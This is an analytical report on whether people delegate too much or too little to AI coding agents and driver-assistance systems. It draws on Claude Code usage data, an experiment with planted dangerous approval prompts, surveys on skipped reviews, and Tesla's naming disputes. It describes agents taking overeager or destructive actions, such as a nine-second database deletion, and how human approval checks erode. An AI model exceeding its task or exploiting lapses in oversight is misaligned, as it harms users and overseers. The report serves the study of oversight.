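Planting errors can also measure people's attention. Each of Anthropic's paid testers saw one planted dangerous command, and 13.6% caught it. If people who read a prompt properly catch 80% of such commands and people who don't read it catch none, only about 17% of the testers were reading properly. However, they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have had little reason to check.

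An employer could run the same test on real work by occasionally showing staff a request that looks dangerous but does nothing if they approve it. A law firm could add an invented case to a draft and remove it before filing if the responsible lawyer missed it. Placing a stopped lorry on a public motorway would be unethical, so drivers would have to be tested on a track or in a simulator, where they are likely to be more alert.

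The most informative data would record ordinary use and what was at stake. For cars, Markey and Blumenthal want NHTSA to collect miles driven, vehicle numbers, crash severity, road type and driving conditions. Many cars' cabin cameras already track where the driver is looking, and adding that data would show how often people look away on the roads where it matters. Pluto has made a small start for agents, sorting sessions by what they produce. Zorz reports that Pluto's software rated about 10% of sessions that wrote code as medium risk or higher, against 3.2% of those that produced things like documents and messages. These ratings are automated, come from a company that sells security, and don't show whether a person checked the work.

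An agent maker could measure over-delegation more closely by taking a random sample of sessions and recording whether the agent was in a sandbox, whether it could reach live data, and how long each prompt stayed on the screen before the user approved it. A short average reading time would matter much less if users slowed down whenever the agent was about to act on something valuable.

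## Do people also grant AI less than it could handle?

A search for skipped checks can only find cases where people delegated too much. A developer who spends an afternoon reading 500 harmless commands may also have misjudged the agent, but nobody reports this because only time was lost. Usage statistics, experiments and surveys are better sources of evidence for under-delegation.

### How long Claude Code works alone

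The most detailed statistics come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which measures the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins work on a request and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

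Experienced users also supervised differently from new ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic thinks new users rarely need to stop the agent midway because they approve each step in advance, while experienced users let it run and step in when something looks wrong.

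On this reading, users replace one check with another as they gain experience. The new check, interrupting the agent, is weaker against sudden damage, since nobody could have interrupted the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. It also seems to serve a different purpose. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the main reasons is specifically about danger.

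The comparison between new and experienced users also has weaknesses. People who reach 750 sessions probably liked the agent from the start, and may always have been bolder than those who gave up after ten. New users may also not have found the settings yet.

Anthropic sampled almost a million individual actions outside Claude Code, taken by agents that customers had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares with a person involved are probably lower. Even so, the figures are far from what we would expect if most agents ran unwatched.

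### Could the models have handled more?

Anthropic infers from these figures that its models could handle more autonomy than they get. One reason is that the longest turns grew smoothly. If capability had been the limit, turns should have jumped in length whenever a better model came out. It seems more likely that users were slowly learning to trust the agent, in which case the older models could already have worked for longer. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

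The smooth growth is some evidence of unused capability, but it comes from very few turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a typical session has about four turns, so perhaps one session in 250 contains a turn from this longest group. A few enthusiasts with bigger projects could double the length of these turns even if nobody else changed how they worked. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly and people had returned from holiday. Anthropic suggests that people may have moved from hobby projects back to more tightly defined work. If so, some of the earlier growth came from people working on projects where mistakes mattered less.

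Short turns are not good evidence of distrust either. Users interrupt fewer than one turn in ten, so most turns end because the agent has finished or has a question. A turn may last only 45 seconds because the user asked for something small. Wary users might keep their requests small on purpose, but we can't tell from turn lengths how many do.

The METR comparison has a bigger problem, because a 50% success rate measures capability and most users need reliability. Suppose the agent is equally likely to fail during each minute's worth of human work. If it completes half of all five-hour tasks, its chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

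0.5^(*t*/5)

The AI would then complete 90% of tasks that take a person 46 minutes and 99% of those that take about four minutes. A user who can tolerate at most one failure in 100 should leave it unchecked only on tasks of up to about four minutes, even though it is capable of five-hour ones. These are minutes of human work, so, as Anthropic also warns, we can't compare them directly with the length of a turn.

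Evidence from real sessions points the same way. In its study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic counted a success as verified if a model judged that the user had got what they wanted and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Users it rated at least intermediate in their subject had verified success in 28% to 33% of sessions. These figures are a minimum, since many successes leave no such evidence. The same users had at least partial success over 90% of the time, but a partial success is still a reason to check the work. Anthropic has a fairly good case that people use less than the models' full capability, but a much weaker one that they would be better off checking less.

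### Rejecting plans, approving commands

Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of single permission requests, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Its session data similarly show that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. People who know more about the subject hand over more. Each prompt from an expert sets off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

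People seem to reserve their caution for the direction of the work. The rejection rates alone don't prove this. Nearly all commands deserve approval, while a plan can be wrong in many ways unrelated to danger, and asking for a different one is an ordinary part of working with somebody.

Checking plans more closely than commands may also be a sensible use of time. If a plan takes two minutes to read and 39% of plans need changing, a developer finds a problem about every five minutes. If a command takes ten seconds to read and one in 1,000 is dangerous, finding a dangerous one takes nearly three hours on average. That might still be worth it, because a dangerous command could do far more damage than a bad plan. But a person who gets bored with commands and not with plans is responding to a real difference in how often reading them turns up a problem.

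A good plan can contain a disastrous step. Fixing a login problem in a test copy was a reasonable job for the agent at PocketOS, and the company's founder would probably have approved a plan to do it. People who keep control of direction limit which jobs an AI system takes on, but they do much less to limit what it does during those jobs.

### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists had evidence of excessive caution long before coding agents existed. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict from business students' applications how well the students had done. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some saw how their own forecasts turned out, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

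In the studies that used this task, people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's, and nearly twice as large in another task, about airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better. Seeing human forecasts go wrong did not make people significantly less likely to use them.

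*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Having a little control may make people comfortable delegating much of the work, like the developer who insists on changing the plan and then approves every command.

Later research suggests the aversion is narrower. *Watch Me Improve* (2021) found no difference in how much people relied on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know. A difference appeared after people saw the advisers make mistakes, but it disappeared if the algorithm visibly learned. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and found no systematic preference for human-written answers.

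Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found that, on average, people responded less favourably to AI than to the alternative by 0.21 standard deviations. This is a small effect, meaning that a random person judging an AI would be less favourable than a random person judging the alternative about 56% of the time. The aversion was close to zero in the most recent years and weaker in more realistic experiments, but stronger in transport and public safety. Another review, described in MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment.

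People may trust machines too little when their errors are frequent and visible, and too much when their errors are rare and serious. This would explain how algorithm aversion and over-delegation can coexist. In the first business-student study, participants repeatedly saw the model miss, by about 23 percentiles on average. A driver whose car has stayed in its lane for months has seen no comparable errors.

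The same person can make both mistakes, accepting bad advice from AI and rejecting good advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for both by having people identify a military target, giving them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and letting them change their answer. The 236 cadets from the US military academy at West Point trusted the algorithm more appropriately than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were volunteers, and the study can't show that their training caused the difference, but it suggests that people can become less averse to AI without becoming more reckless.

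Too little trust in automated systems can be as deadly as too much. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

### People who won't ride in a driverless car

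Many people surveyed about self-driving cars are wary of them. In early 2025, 13% of American drivers said they would trust riding in one, up from 9% a year earlier, and six in ten were afraid to, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025). In Britain, 73% of people are uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share of any country in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*.

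Some of this reluctance comes from concerns other than machines failing. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that British people fear job losses most. That fear could keep driverless cars off the road, and making the cars safer would not ease it. People are also not suspicious of all automation. Zhang and colleagues found that American drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis but more comfortable with fully automated trains.

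People's actions may differ from what they say. In a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents in spring 2026, only 5% had recently used a driverless ride service, and most doubted that such services were safe (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026)). Some of the other 95% may not have needed a taxi, or may live where the service doesn't go. In YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026), Americans' impression of Waymo got worse during the year while more of them considered using it.

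Refusing a driverless car is under-delegation only if the car is safer than the alternative. Kapoor and colleagues think it is. If they are right, someone who refuses a robotaxi but texts while driving with Autopilot on trusts the more reliable system too little and the less reliable one too much. The surveys don't show how many people do both, but it would not be very surprising if some did, because refusing a robotaxi takes one decision while supervising Autopilot takes constant attention.

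### A bold minority

Both mistakes can also coexist because users differ. Suppose 1,000 people use an agent that can do 100 kinds of task, and each person has it do every task once a month. It fails once in 2,000 attempts at each of 40 tasks and once in 100 attempts at each of the other 60. A check costs $5 and always catches a failure, and an uncaught failure costs $2,000. Checking is therefore worthwhile for the riskier tasks, where it averts an expected loss of $20, but not for the safer ones, where it averts only $1.

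Now suppose that users drop checks on the safest tasks first, but stop at different points:

| Users | Tasks each leaves unchecked | Uncaught failures a month | Monthly cost of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 cautious | 10 | 1.5 | $36,000, from needless checks |
| 600 in the middle | 25 | 7.5 | $36,000, from needless checks |
| 100 bold | 90 | 52 | $75,000, from missing checks |

The median user leaves only 25 tasks unchecked and the average is 27, well below the 40 that would be sensible and the 100 that the agent is capable of. Incident reports would mostly describe people who let the agent do nearly everything, because the boldest tenth of users cause 85% of the failures. Needless checks cause almost as much total loss as missing ones, but they would not make the news.

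The result depends on the checks working well. If they caught only 80% of failures, the careful 900 would miss so many that the bold group would cause less than a third of the total.

Real users sometimes differ this much. A single driver accounted for most of the lockouts in the IIHS study of Autopilot. But a reckless tenth of users can't explain all over-delegation, because distraction rose with automation in all three groups of Volvo drivers, and most Claude Code users have loosened their approval settings at some point.

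In the example, caution strongly limits how much most people delegate to AI but barely limits a few bold users. Which group matters more depends partly on whether others will copy the bold users, and at present they have little reason to. Compared with a user in the middle, a bold user saves $60 a month by dropping needless checks but loses $750 by dropping useful ones, so boldness would be a disadvantage in the market as long as bold users paid for their own failures.

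Better reliability would reverse this. If the agent failed only once in 2,000 attempts at every task, the bold users would be right to leave 90 tasks unchecked, and each user in the middle would be spending $300 a month on needless checks. Only reluctance that persisted after the reasons for it were gone would still limit autonomy. The experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that such reluctance is fairly weak and getting weaker.

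## Why does supervision weaken with use?

People stop checking AI systems in two ways. Some decide to give up the check, for example by turning off approval prompts. Others leave the check in place but stop doing it, like a developer who clicks "yes" on every prompt without reading. Only the decision clearly shows that someone was willing to hand over control, because the developer who stopped reading may still distrust the agent and may not have noticed that they stopped.

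Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me* and heard about both conscious and unnoticed lapses in checking. One user knew he was skipping the evaluation and called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that when she was really busy she might not even realise she was doing it. A third noticed the lapse only after an AI had cited an article that did not exist. Twelve interviews can't show which kind of lapse is more common, and people can't report lapses they never noticed.

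### Watching for rare failures

Psychologists described this problem in factories and cockpits long before coding agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants where engineers automate the process and leave a human operator to watch for faults. Vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person can monitor a display effectively for at most about half an hour if very little happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody must notice when the alarm breaks, and operators don't effectively monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time.

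A classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them record readings in a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Clicking "approve" has the same weakness, since a person can do it without reading what they are approving.

The half-hour limit comes from the strain of watching, whereas automation complacency has more to do with competition for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one. It affected experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not cure it. This fits a developer who answers email while an agent works, and the volunteers who handled their phones more when the car was steering.

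People also habituate to approval prompts, meaning they respond less as the prompts keep repeating. A prompt that has appeared 200 times without a problem gets less attention than it did the first time. Some of this is sensible, because 200 harmless prompts are evidence that the next one will be harmless too. But the 201st prompt can look much like the others even if far more depends on it.

Even attentive people may supervise poorly if they have lost the knowledge the task requires. Bainbridge warned that operators who only monitor a process forget how to run it, and that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, might therefore require the most investment in training. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who supervise AI agents are losing skills in the same way. They cite developers who treat an agent's plan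 as a reliable guide to what it will do, and who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on lost skills comes from other uses of AI, so it is unclear how quickly developers lose the ability to supervise an agent.

### One dangerous command per session

The most direct measurement for coding agents comes from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, which used 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

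Overall, 143 people (13.6%) blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Habituation would produce a decline like this, but it can't explain most of the failures. If every tester had been as alert as those who met the command early, about 179 would have blocked it, 36 more than the 143 who did. But 910 approved it, so most of the problem was already present near the start of the session. Some testers may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from their normal work, and others may not have understood the command.

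Many participants may not have cared, since none of their own data was at risk. But people often try harder when they know they are being evaluated, so the study's setting could have biased the result in either direction.

The decline could be partly a selection effect. Anthropic does not say how it chose when each tester saw the command. Testers who never read the prompts would have reached 50 prompts sooner, so the late group may have contained more of them.

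Anthropic also had an interest in justifying auto mode, and reported that its automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. "Clearly dangerous" commands may be easier for such a reviewer to catch than agents' actual mistakes. The reviewer missed 17% in an earlier test on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, many of which would have looked closer to what the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged then that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action. None of this explains away the testers' low catch rate, but an independent team should repeat the study with something at stake.

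### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reported in its engineering post on auto mode that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it gave a figure of 97%. It takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, but careful people would also approve nearly everything.

Suppose a user is asked to approve 1,000 commands, one of which is dangerous, and rejects 30. A careful user might reject the dangerous command and 29 others that were clumsy or unnecessary. A careless user might reject 30 at random, and would have only a 3% chance of stopping the dangerous one. Both would have an approval rate of 97%, so we can't tell them apart without knowing which commands they rejected.

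The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Rejections fell by more than half, possibly because people became less careful, because newer models proposed fewer commands worth rejecting, or because the two figures cover different groups of users.

Testers blocked the planted dangerous commands about four and a half times as often as users reject ordinary prompts, which suggests that some testers were reading the prompts. After 50 prompts, however, they blocked only 5% of the planted commands, barely above the 3% of prompts that users reject in normal work. The comparison is rough because the groups differ, but by then the testers seem to have hardly distinguished a dangerous command from a routine one.

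### Careful with code, careless with commands

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked how carefully the developers reviewed the agent's code and how often they approved seven types of action without close review. These included running destructive commands, reading passwords and other sensitive files, and using the internet or other connected tools.

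Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. People who review code carefully evidently don't review every action carefully. This makes some sense, because code stays in the project, where the developer and colleagues can look at it again, while a command may delete something and leave no trace in the code.

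Frequent lapses were concentrated in the same developers. The share who often skipped close review ranged from 21% for sensitive files to 36% for internet access and connected tools. Even if the share had been 21% for all seven types, and answers for each type had been independent, about 81% of developers would have often skipped close review for at least one. The actual figure for the whole sample was 64%, and about a third of developers reported no frequent lapses.

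Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of any. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, although heavy users might both hear more stories and review fewer prompts closely. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or disrupt operations, also reported approving actions without close review more often for six of the seven types of action.

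The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show that hearing about disasters makes people reckless. Some developers may have learned about incidents because their own habits had got them into trouble. Others may have shifted their effort to watching the agent's output and interrupting it, as 57% of the sample said they do. Wu and colleagues note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, so they treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. Their results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that people would supervise agents properly if they knew the dangers.

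In a smaller study, this gap between knowledge and behaviour appeared within an hour. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then had them do coding tasks with an AI assistant. None mentioned security requirements in their first prompt, not even those who had just explained the relevant risks. They tended to leave security for the review afterwards, when it had to compete with deadlines.

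### Habit, fatigue and deadlines

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners what they do when a permission prompt appears. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about prompts, only 48% said they read the requests carefully, while about a third said they skim them and a fifth said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

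One interviewee said they worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. A third, asked to deliver work in three hours, said he would just test the result and ship it without reading anything.

These are different causes. The person who stopped caring had become used to the prompts, while the one with the deadline knew what he was skipping and why. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so software that learns from past approvals should not assume that the user wanted them. Otherwise an agent could gain formal permission for an action that its user once approved only because he was too tired to read the prompt.

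People's accounts of their own attention are not very reliable. In the same survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. They do seem to ration their attention, since about three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and nearly two thirds said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they really do this, permission prompts protect them better than an average catch rate suggests. But the command in Anthropic's study was clearly dangerous and presumably unexpected, and most testers still approved it.

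### People who asked to be asked

Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment that distinguishes what people want to control from what they do while supervising an AI. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

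One group of 34 approved or denied every action as it came up. A second group of 35 first wrote rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. For each, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. The remaining 44 had an automated reviewer that approved some actions and referred the rest to them.

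The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so they rarely handed over control in advance. When the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 133 of 199, or 67%. The group that wrote no rules and reviewed each action individually approved 40%.

Those two percentages are not quite comparable, because people who had chosen "never" did not see the prompts, so the people who answered them were less wary. But even counting everything their "never" rules blocked, the rule-writers stopped 40% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 60% in the other group, and they felt just as much in control.

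Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the whole study took about 11 minutes and the rule-writers saw fewer prompts than the group that did better. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already been careful, but Yan did not test this. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome. The study also involved no real money or messages, so participants lost nothing by approving requests.

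Even so, the experiment shows how someone can strongly prefer to keep control and then exercise it weakly. Telling an AI to "ask me first" feels cautious, but it only postpones the decision until the person is busy with something else and the easiest answer is yes.

### How much protection do unread prompts give?

If people barely read approval prompts, turning the prompts off removes less protection than it seems to. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous commands. Users who read carefully and catch 80% let 200 through, while users who catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, let 864 through. Most of the protection is lost when people stop reading, which lets through 664 more commands. Turning off the prompts lets through only the remaining 136, or 50 at the late testers' 5% catch rate. An agent's effective autonomy may therefore grow long before anyone changes its granted autonomy.

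Some approval prompts would do little to protect even a user who read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of file damage by agents, examined 290 reports. In 80 of them the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), most approval prompts in commercial agents show only the raw command on a single line.

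Prompts are useful even when the user doesn't read them. They stop the agent while the user is at lunch, so it can't make 50 mistakes in a row before anyone returns. They also let the user become careful again, perhaps after a bad experience, without having to turn the prompts back on.

A more reliable agent can do more damage than the one it replaces if users pay less attention to it. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 80% of those. In a million commands, 200 dangerous ones get through. If a new agent is twice as reliable but its users catch only 13.6% of its dangerous commands, 432 get through, which is more than twice the damage. But an agent more than five times as reliable as the old one would do less damage even with no supervision, because fewer than 200 of its million commands would be dangerous.

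### Weak willingness or weak attention?

Whether these lapses count against the willingness brake depends partly on whether people don't want to supervise AI or can't keep it up, because people who wrongly believe they are checking its work have not decided to trust it. The vigilance research and Yan's experiment suggest that attention is a large part of the problem. So does the second part of the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced errors. They readily noticed errors that made a test fail visibly, but often missed errors when nothing signalled a problem, and were frequently still confident in the result.

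Inattention is not a complete excuse, though. A third of Salerno's respondents knew they had become less careful, and the developer with the three-hour deadline knew he was not going to read anything. Someone who realises they no longer read the prompts but keeps relying on them has, in effect, decided to accept the risk, even if they never changed a setting.

It makes little practical difference why a person stops reading approval prompts. Even sincere reluctance to give an agent autonomy can't restrain the agent if it depends on that person's review. Experts have the same trouble and practice doesn't remove it, so this weakness will probably last.

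Weak attention does less damage to precautions that people take once. A developer who puts an agent in a sandbox, withholds a password or forbids it to delete anything needs to be cautious for ten minutes, and the protection remains when they get bored. If people were willing to limit AI but unable to keep watching it, we would expect them to use such precautions often, especially when they give an agent more autonomy. But only 53% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey restricted what their agents could access, and 51% in Salerno and colleagues' set limits in advance. Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave their agents more autonomy made up for it with more safeguards.

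## How much of it comes from names, advertising and default settings?

Boredom and habit would weaken supervision whatever a company called its product, but vendors can make the problem worse. A name or an advertisement can persuade people that a system fails less often than it does, so that checking it seems pointless. A vendor can also design the product so that skipping the check is easier than doing it.

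If vendors cause most over-delegation, careless use is weaker evidence about human caution. A driver who thinks his car can drive itself doesn't know he is taking a risk by leaving a Level 2 system unwatched, so he hasn't accepted that risk. His behaviour should improve once the name, advertisement or setting is corrected. If people over-delegate almost as much with a strict default and a name that doesn't oversell the system, most of the problem has other causes.

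### What people infer from a name

The best-known evidence on names is a telephone survey that IIHS carried out in 2018 and published in 2019. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports that interviewers asked a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers which activities would be safe while a Level 2 system was on. Each driver heard two of five product names, chosen at random, without the carmaker's name or any description of the system.

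In a survey about driver-assistance systems, 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system called "Autopilot", compared with 33% for "ProPILOT Assist" and 27% for "Super Cruise" (InsideEVs, *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot*). Six percent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems (IIHS, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019).

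People were randomly assigned to hear different names, so the names must explain nearly all of these differences. But "Autopilot" was already famous, so some people may have been responding to news stories or videos about Teslas rather than to the word itself.

The survey also shows that a name can lead people to underestimate a product. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, yet only 27% of people thought this was safe. On another question, people were equally mistaken about the two names. In IIHS's *MD CAV Driving automation research program* (2022), a set of slides with more of the results, 37% thought it safe to keep a foot away from the pedals under either name.

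Few of the people surveyed had driven a car with such a system, so their answers are first impressions that an owner would have months to revise.

### The same car under two names

Testing whether names affect behaviour requires changing the name and watching people drive. Singer and Jenness (2020) came close to this in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*. They recruited 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system and put them in a Cadillac with Super Cruise, after covering every logo. Half the drivers were told the system was called "AutonoDrive", and half were told it was called "DriveAssist".

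The two groups also received different training. Both versions contained the same safety information and nothing false, but the AutonoDrive version emphasized the system's capabilities, while the DriveAssist version emphasized its limitations. The AutonoDrive brochure showed the driver smiling with her hands behind her head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded enthusiastic until he reached the system's limitations, which he read quickly in a flat voice. The experiment therefore tests the combined effect of the name and the rest of the sales pitch.

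Each person then drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher in the passenger seat. Cameras recorded their hands during four two-minute stretches. In the first, the AutonoDrive group had both hands away from the wheel 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the DriveAssist group. Over all four, the figures were 88% and 77%. According to a summary by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which published the study, the AutonoDrive group also kept their feet away from the pedals more and were more likely to take at least five seconds (440 feet at 60 mph) to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control.

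The sales pitch made a modest difference. The averages imply that the DriveAssist group had their hands away about 82% of the time in the last three stretches. By then, a short drive had made the cautiously trained drivers as relaxed as the enthusiastically trained ones had been at the start. Over the whole drive, the pitch accounts for 11 of the AutonoDrive group's 88 percentage points, or about an eighth.

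Driving the car also gave people false beliefs that the training had not. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought the system would probably or definitely slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high. Afterwards, 62% thought so. But some differences between the groups remained after the drive, when only 44% of the AutonoDrive group knew that the system could not respond to cars beside them, compared with 84% of the DriveAssist group.

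Nearly everyone in both groups knew they had to pay attention all the time. The pitch seems to have changed how much they trusted the car but not what they thought the rules were, so stating the rules more clearly would not have helped much.

Hands are an imperfect measure of over-delegation here, because Super Cruise allows drivers to let go, and somebody with folded arms may be watching the road closely. Singer and Jenness describe a 2018 German simulator study that measured attention more directly. Some drivers received an introduction designed to raise their trust in an automated car, and others received one designed to lower it. The first group spent more time looking at something other than the road or the instruments, and they were more likely to crash when they suddenly had to take over. But the simulated car was more automated than a Level 2 system, and its drivers were allowed to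 look away until it signaled them to take over. Again, the whole introduction differed rather than just the name.

The Volvo field study fits this pattern. Drivers whose instructors had stressed the system's limits also grew more distracted, though more slowly than the rest. A cautious introduction seems to delay complacency more than prevent it.

Two older experiments on adaptive cruise control, also summarised by Singer and Jenness, help to explain why. In one, people given an overly flattering description of the system trusted it less with each drive, and ended up trusting it less than people given an accurate description. In the other, drivers learned about the system's limitations and then gradually forgot those they never encountered. Drivers apparently stop believing an exaggerated description if they see the system fail often enough, but when failures are rare, they forget even accurate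 warnings.

### What Tesla told its customers

Tesla's critics have long said that its marketing encourages drivers to stop watching the road. In October 2016, a year after Autopilot reached customers, Germany's transport regulator called the name misleading and asked Tesla to stop using it in advertisements (DW's *Germany to Tesla* (2016)), but the company kept the name.

From May 2021 Tesla's website advertised a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) points out that none of Tesla's cars could do this. The department, which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, brought a case against Tesla in 2023. Tesla then changed the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In December 2025 the department ruled that "Autopilot" and "Full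 Self-Driving Capability" had misled customers and broken state law. It gave Tesla 60 days to correct its use of "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days.

Tesla complied, and by February 17, 2026, it had stopped using the misleading name "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)). In January it had also discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. Electrek observed that this steered owners towards FSD, which costs $99 a month. FSD does more of the driving than Autopilot did, and its name includes "self-driving".

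The Californian regulator accepted that "(Supervised)" made the name clear enough, but on October 6, 2026, Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading because the driver must pay attention at all times and remains fully responsible. Tesla had already offered to sell the system as "Tesla Assisted Driving", and Germany agreed to support its approval across the EU, according to Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, welcomed the decision (Mannes and Murray (2026), in *Musk welcomes German backing for Tesla driver assistance tech*).

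In *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, Lambert (2026) found that Tesla's new German web page was a translation of the American one with a different product name. The page still claimed that the system was seven times safer than human drivers and ended with a section headed "The future is autonomous".

The renaming could at least help researchers measure how much the name matters. Tesla now sells much the same system as "Assisted Driving" in Germany and "Full Self-Driving" in America, and its cabin cameras can detect when drivers look away. If German drivers became more attentive after October, compared with drivers elsewhere, the name would be a likely reason. The effect might be small, because most current owners bought the system under the old name and will probably keep calling it FSD.

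Musk's own remarks may matter more than any product name. In November 2025 he told shareholders that texting while driving was "really what people want to do". When somebody asked him on X a month later whether drivers could text while using the latest version of FSD, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, notes that texting while driving is illegal in nearly every American state, and that the Model Y manual forbids using handheld devices while Autopilot features are on.

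A driver who texts because of that answer is still over-delegating if the car is not reliable enough. But he is choosing between two versions of the manufacturer's advice more than ignoring it, and the more convenient version comes from the person in charge.

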